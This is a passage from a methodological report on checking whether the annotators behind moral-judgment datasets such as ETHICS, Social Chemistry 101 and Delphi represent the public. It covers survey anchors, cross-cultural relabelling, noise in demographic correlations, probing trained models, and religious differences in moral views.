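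The survey should also be recent. Acceptance of gambling, birth control and three other behaviours fell by 6 to 9 points between Gallup's 2025 and 2026 polls. An annotator pool that matched the public in 2026 could have looked skewed when compared with the 2025 figures.

For other countries, the World Values Survey is the obvious source. Its respondents rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable each behaviour is. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that people in some countries may avoid the ends of the scale. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing how people rank the behaviours, although this hides real differences in how strict people are overall.

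A team can also build directly on survey answers. *PLURAL* (2026) uses a combined survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries because its researchers judged worldwide crowdsourcing too difficult. Interviewers usually questioned a nationally representative sample of at least 1,200 people per country, face to face. The survey covers people much better than any crowd dataset in this report. But its questions are short and general, so someone's answer about divorce doesn't show how they would judge a particular couple.

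An outsider often can't reach the original annotators, especially now that Mechanical Turk has closed. Surveying new workers recruited with the same filters can show which views that recruitment method tends to bring in, but not what the original workers believed. A match on anchor items is good evidence only for similar topics. A pool may match the public on abortion and gambling but differ on what adult children owe their parents.

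### Relabelling by new groups

Another check is to have people from a different group label the existing items. Hendrycks and colleagues had ten workers in India label each short scenario in ETHICS. The workers' majority answer, with ties broken at random, matched 93.9% of the original labels.

This is only weak evidence that the labels hold across cultures, because the consensus filter and the ban on divisive topics had probably already removed the items on which Indians and Americans were most likely to disagree.

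Taking a majority vote also hid individual disagreement. If 26% of the Indian workers had disagreed with the original label on every item, the majority of ten would still have matched it about 94% of the time. The 93.9% figure is therefore compatible with anything from near-unanimity on most items to substantial dissent on all of them. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require the individual labels.

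The workers were also unusual among Indians. They read English, used an American platform and had probably done other tasks for American customers. Some may have given the answer they thought the customer wanted. None of the scenarios came from writers in India, so relabelling couldn't show whether the dataset was missing moral problems that are common there.

Finally, there was no comparison group. If ten new American workers per item had matched the original labels 94% of the time, the Indian result would suggest almost no cultural difference, whereas a 99% match would suggest a real difference, or at least more misunderstandings.

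*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports a better test of Social Chemistry 101. The researchers chose 300 items that seemed likely to be controversial and had 612 unpaid volunteers rate how acceptable each action was. The volunteers came from LabintheWild, a website where people take part in studies to learn about themselves. For each demographic group, the researchers averaged the ratings of each item and correlated the averages with the dataset's labels.

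They concluded that the labels align best with white, college-educated and younger people from English-speaking countries. But some groups gave very few ratings, and a noisy average correlates less well with anything. The expected correlation is roughly

true correlation × √R

where R is the reliability of the group's average, from the Spearman–Brown formula. The last column below shows the correlation each group would get if it shared the views of volunteers from English-speaking countries exactly and differed only in its number of ratings. It assumes a reliability of 0.5 for a single volunteer, close to the alpha of 0.51 among people from English-speaking countries.

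| Volunteers | Ratings per item | Correlation with the dataset | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 27.6 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Confucian countries | 1.8 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| African and Islamic countries | 1.1 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| White | 10.3 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Black | 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Christian | 6.6 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Muslim | 1.1 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Native English speakers | 24.5 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
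| Other native languages | 7.2 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Noise alone could explain the gap between Black and white volunteers and the low figure for African and Islamic countries. The study had too few ratings to tell whether these groups agree with the dataset. The gap for people whose native language isn't English is harder to attribute to noise, because they supplied over seven ratings per item and their ratings still correlated much less well than expected. Some of them may have misread the English, so moral views may explain only part of this gap.

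Correlation also doesn't measure how strict a group is overall. If one group rated every action a full point worse than another, both would have the same correlation with the dataset. The level matters in an example from Santy and colleagues, where women gave "telling a woman what to do" an average of −1.33, which the researchers class as "bad", and men gave it −0.38, or "okay".

Santy and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers select themselves and that small groups may not be typical. Their study is still a more informative test than the Indian relabelling of ETHICS because of its controversial items and its comparison group. The later *D3code* comparison was larger, but it covered offensive language.

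*Agreement Is Not Alignment* used a much smaller pool of five people with a broadly Central European background. They relabelled selected ETHICS items, with three of them judging each one. The paper warns against treating them as culturally representative. Its question about reasons is the most useful part for an audit.

A researcher planning a relabelling study should:

1. Draw items at random from the draft dataset, before any filter, and add some from writers in the new group.
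2. Recruit at least 20 people per group for each item, along with new people from the original group.
3. Translate the items where necessary, and ask a factual question about each one to find misunderstandings.
4. Compare the full label distributions, then read the items with the largest differences.

### Testing a model trained on the labels

If a team releases a model but not its labels, an outsider can query the model. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) queried Delphi in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* They expected its answers to resemble the views of young, English-speaking North Americans, because such people had probably supplied most of its training data.

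To test Delphi, the researchers adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use with people. Delphi could answer only good, bad or neutral, so they turned each statement in one questionnaire and half of another into ten prompts. They gave one point for each answer that supported the statement's principle and half a point for each neutral answer.

Delphi's answers gave more weight to personal freedom than to religion or community, and more to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. It accepted every statement that everyone's welfare matters equally and rejected every statement that harming someone can serve a greater good. Fraser and colleagues compared this pattern with published research and found it closest to the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners.

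Fraser and colleagues also gave Delphi the five stories about offensive but harmless acts that Haidt and colleagues had used, such as the one about eating the family dog. They expected Delphi to rate the acts as acceptable, but it rated all five as wrong. On this test, its answers were closer to those of the lower-class adults in Philadelphia than to those of the higher-class adults, even though its annotators were more like the higher-class adults.

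Delphi may just have labelled anything odd as wrong. It also labelled 11 of 16 harmless breaches of convention as wrong, including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad. Its answers depended on wording, too. Its support for the idea that following scripture can't be wrong was 10 out of 10, but its support for the same idea about religious tradition was 3.5 out of 10.

The evidence that Delphi's answers reflect its annotators' views is suggestive but not strong. No people answered the adapted prompts, so Delphi's answers were compared with the general tendencies of groups who had answered different questions. Delphi's underlying language model had also been trained on a great deal of other text before it was trained on any moral labels. A better test would give the same prompts to people from several groups and to the model before and after its moral training, because only the change in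 the model's answers could come from the moral dataset.

Fraser and colleagues report that Delphi's answer to "Aborting a baby" changed from "It's murder" in an early version to "It's acceptable" in a later one. Neither answer could represent a public that is split almost evenly on abortion.

### Views that standard demographics miss

Many researchers check their pool for age and gender. For some moral questions these matter much less than religion.

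| American adults | Consider having an abortion morally wrong |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 40% |
| Aged 65 and over | 49% |
| Women | 44% |
| Men | 51% |
| White evangelical Protestants | 78% |
| White Protestants who are not evangelical | 39% |
| Black Protestants | 47% |
| Catholics | 55% |
| Jews | 21% |
| Atheists | 11% |

An annotator pool could match the country's age and gender mix perfectly and still differ greatly from it in views on abortion. In the Sentience Institute's survey, the share of people without a religion was 14 percentage points higher in the Prolific sample than in the comparison sample. If these additional people replaced Christians, the share calling abortion wrong would fall by about 5 points, because 59% of Christians and 23% of people without a religion hold that view, according to Evans and Corichi.

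Broad religious labels also combine groups with different views. "Protestant" covers both the group at 78% and the group at 39% in the table. Religious groups also can't be ranked on a single scale from strict to permissive, because Catholics are less likely than white evangelicals to consider abortion wrong but more likely to consider contraception wrong (13% against 4%). Researchers should therefore ask about denomination and religious attendance, and include anchor items on several subjects that divide believers.

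Recruiting the right people doesn't help if the question prevents them from expressing their view. *The disciplinary soul of AI* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a project in Bangladesh in which three Hindu and three Muslim annotators rated more than 4,000 posts about religious conflict for toxicity on a scale of 1 to 10. One post said that hijab and peace don't go together and that readers should choose one and ban the other. A Muslim annotator recognised it as the kind of threat that had preceded real violence. But the post named no victim and didn't explicitly threaten harm, so the rules pushed her towards a score of 2 or 3.

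Ahmed argues that such software treats a secular Western outlook as neutral. The essay covers only one room, so it can't show how common this is, and a better rule about veiled threats might have solved this particular problem. But the example shows why counting Muslim annotators isn't enough. Even with someone in the pool who understood the post, the dataset could have recorded the opposite of what she knew.

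As a simple safeguard, researchers can add an optional text box with the question, "Is there anything important about this case that your answer doesn't show?" If members of one group use it much more than others, the original question probably doesn't suit them. Researchers can also look for groups they didn't think to ask about by clustering annotators with similar labels, then asking some of them to explain their answers. A cluster might consist of vegans, pacifists or people who have worked in care homes.

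People outside the annotator pool can find gaps that no analysis of the labels would reveal. A researcher could show a sample of the items to a few dozen members of a religious community and ask which duties are missing. They might name fasting, modest dress or lending without interest. The researcher can use each answer to add new situations and decide whom to recruit.

### Matching claims to evidence

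| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| These annotators judged the items this way | Unmerged labels, the exact question and the exclusions | A file of majority answers |
| The pool is diverse | The number of people and labels in each group, for traits that matter to the topic | A list of traits on which people varied |
| The labels show what adults in a country think | A representative sample, or a close match on recent anchor items about similar subjects | Matching age and gender |
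| The dataset covers everyday moral life | A comparison with outside topic lists, and a count of what the team removed | A large number of items |
| The dataset records a range of moral views | Label distributions on contested items, with enough people from the groups most likely to disagree | A varied pool whose answers the team merged |
| The labels hold in another country | Relabelling of unfiltered items in local languages, with a comparison group, plus situations from local writers | A majority vote on clear cases |
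| Nearly everyone agrees | Low dissent within each group that has a known reason to object | High agreement in the whole pool |
| A model reflects its annotators' views | The same prompts put to people and to the model before and after training | A resemblance to published averages |
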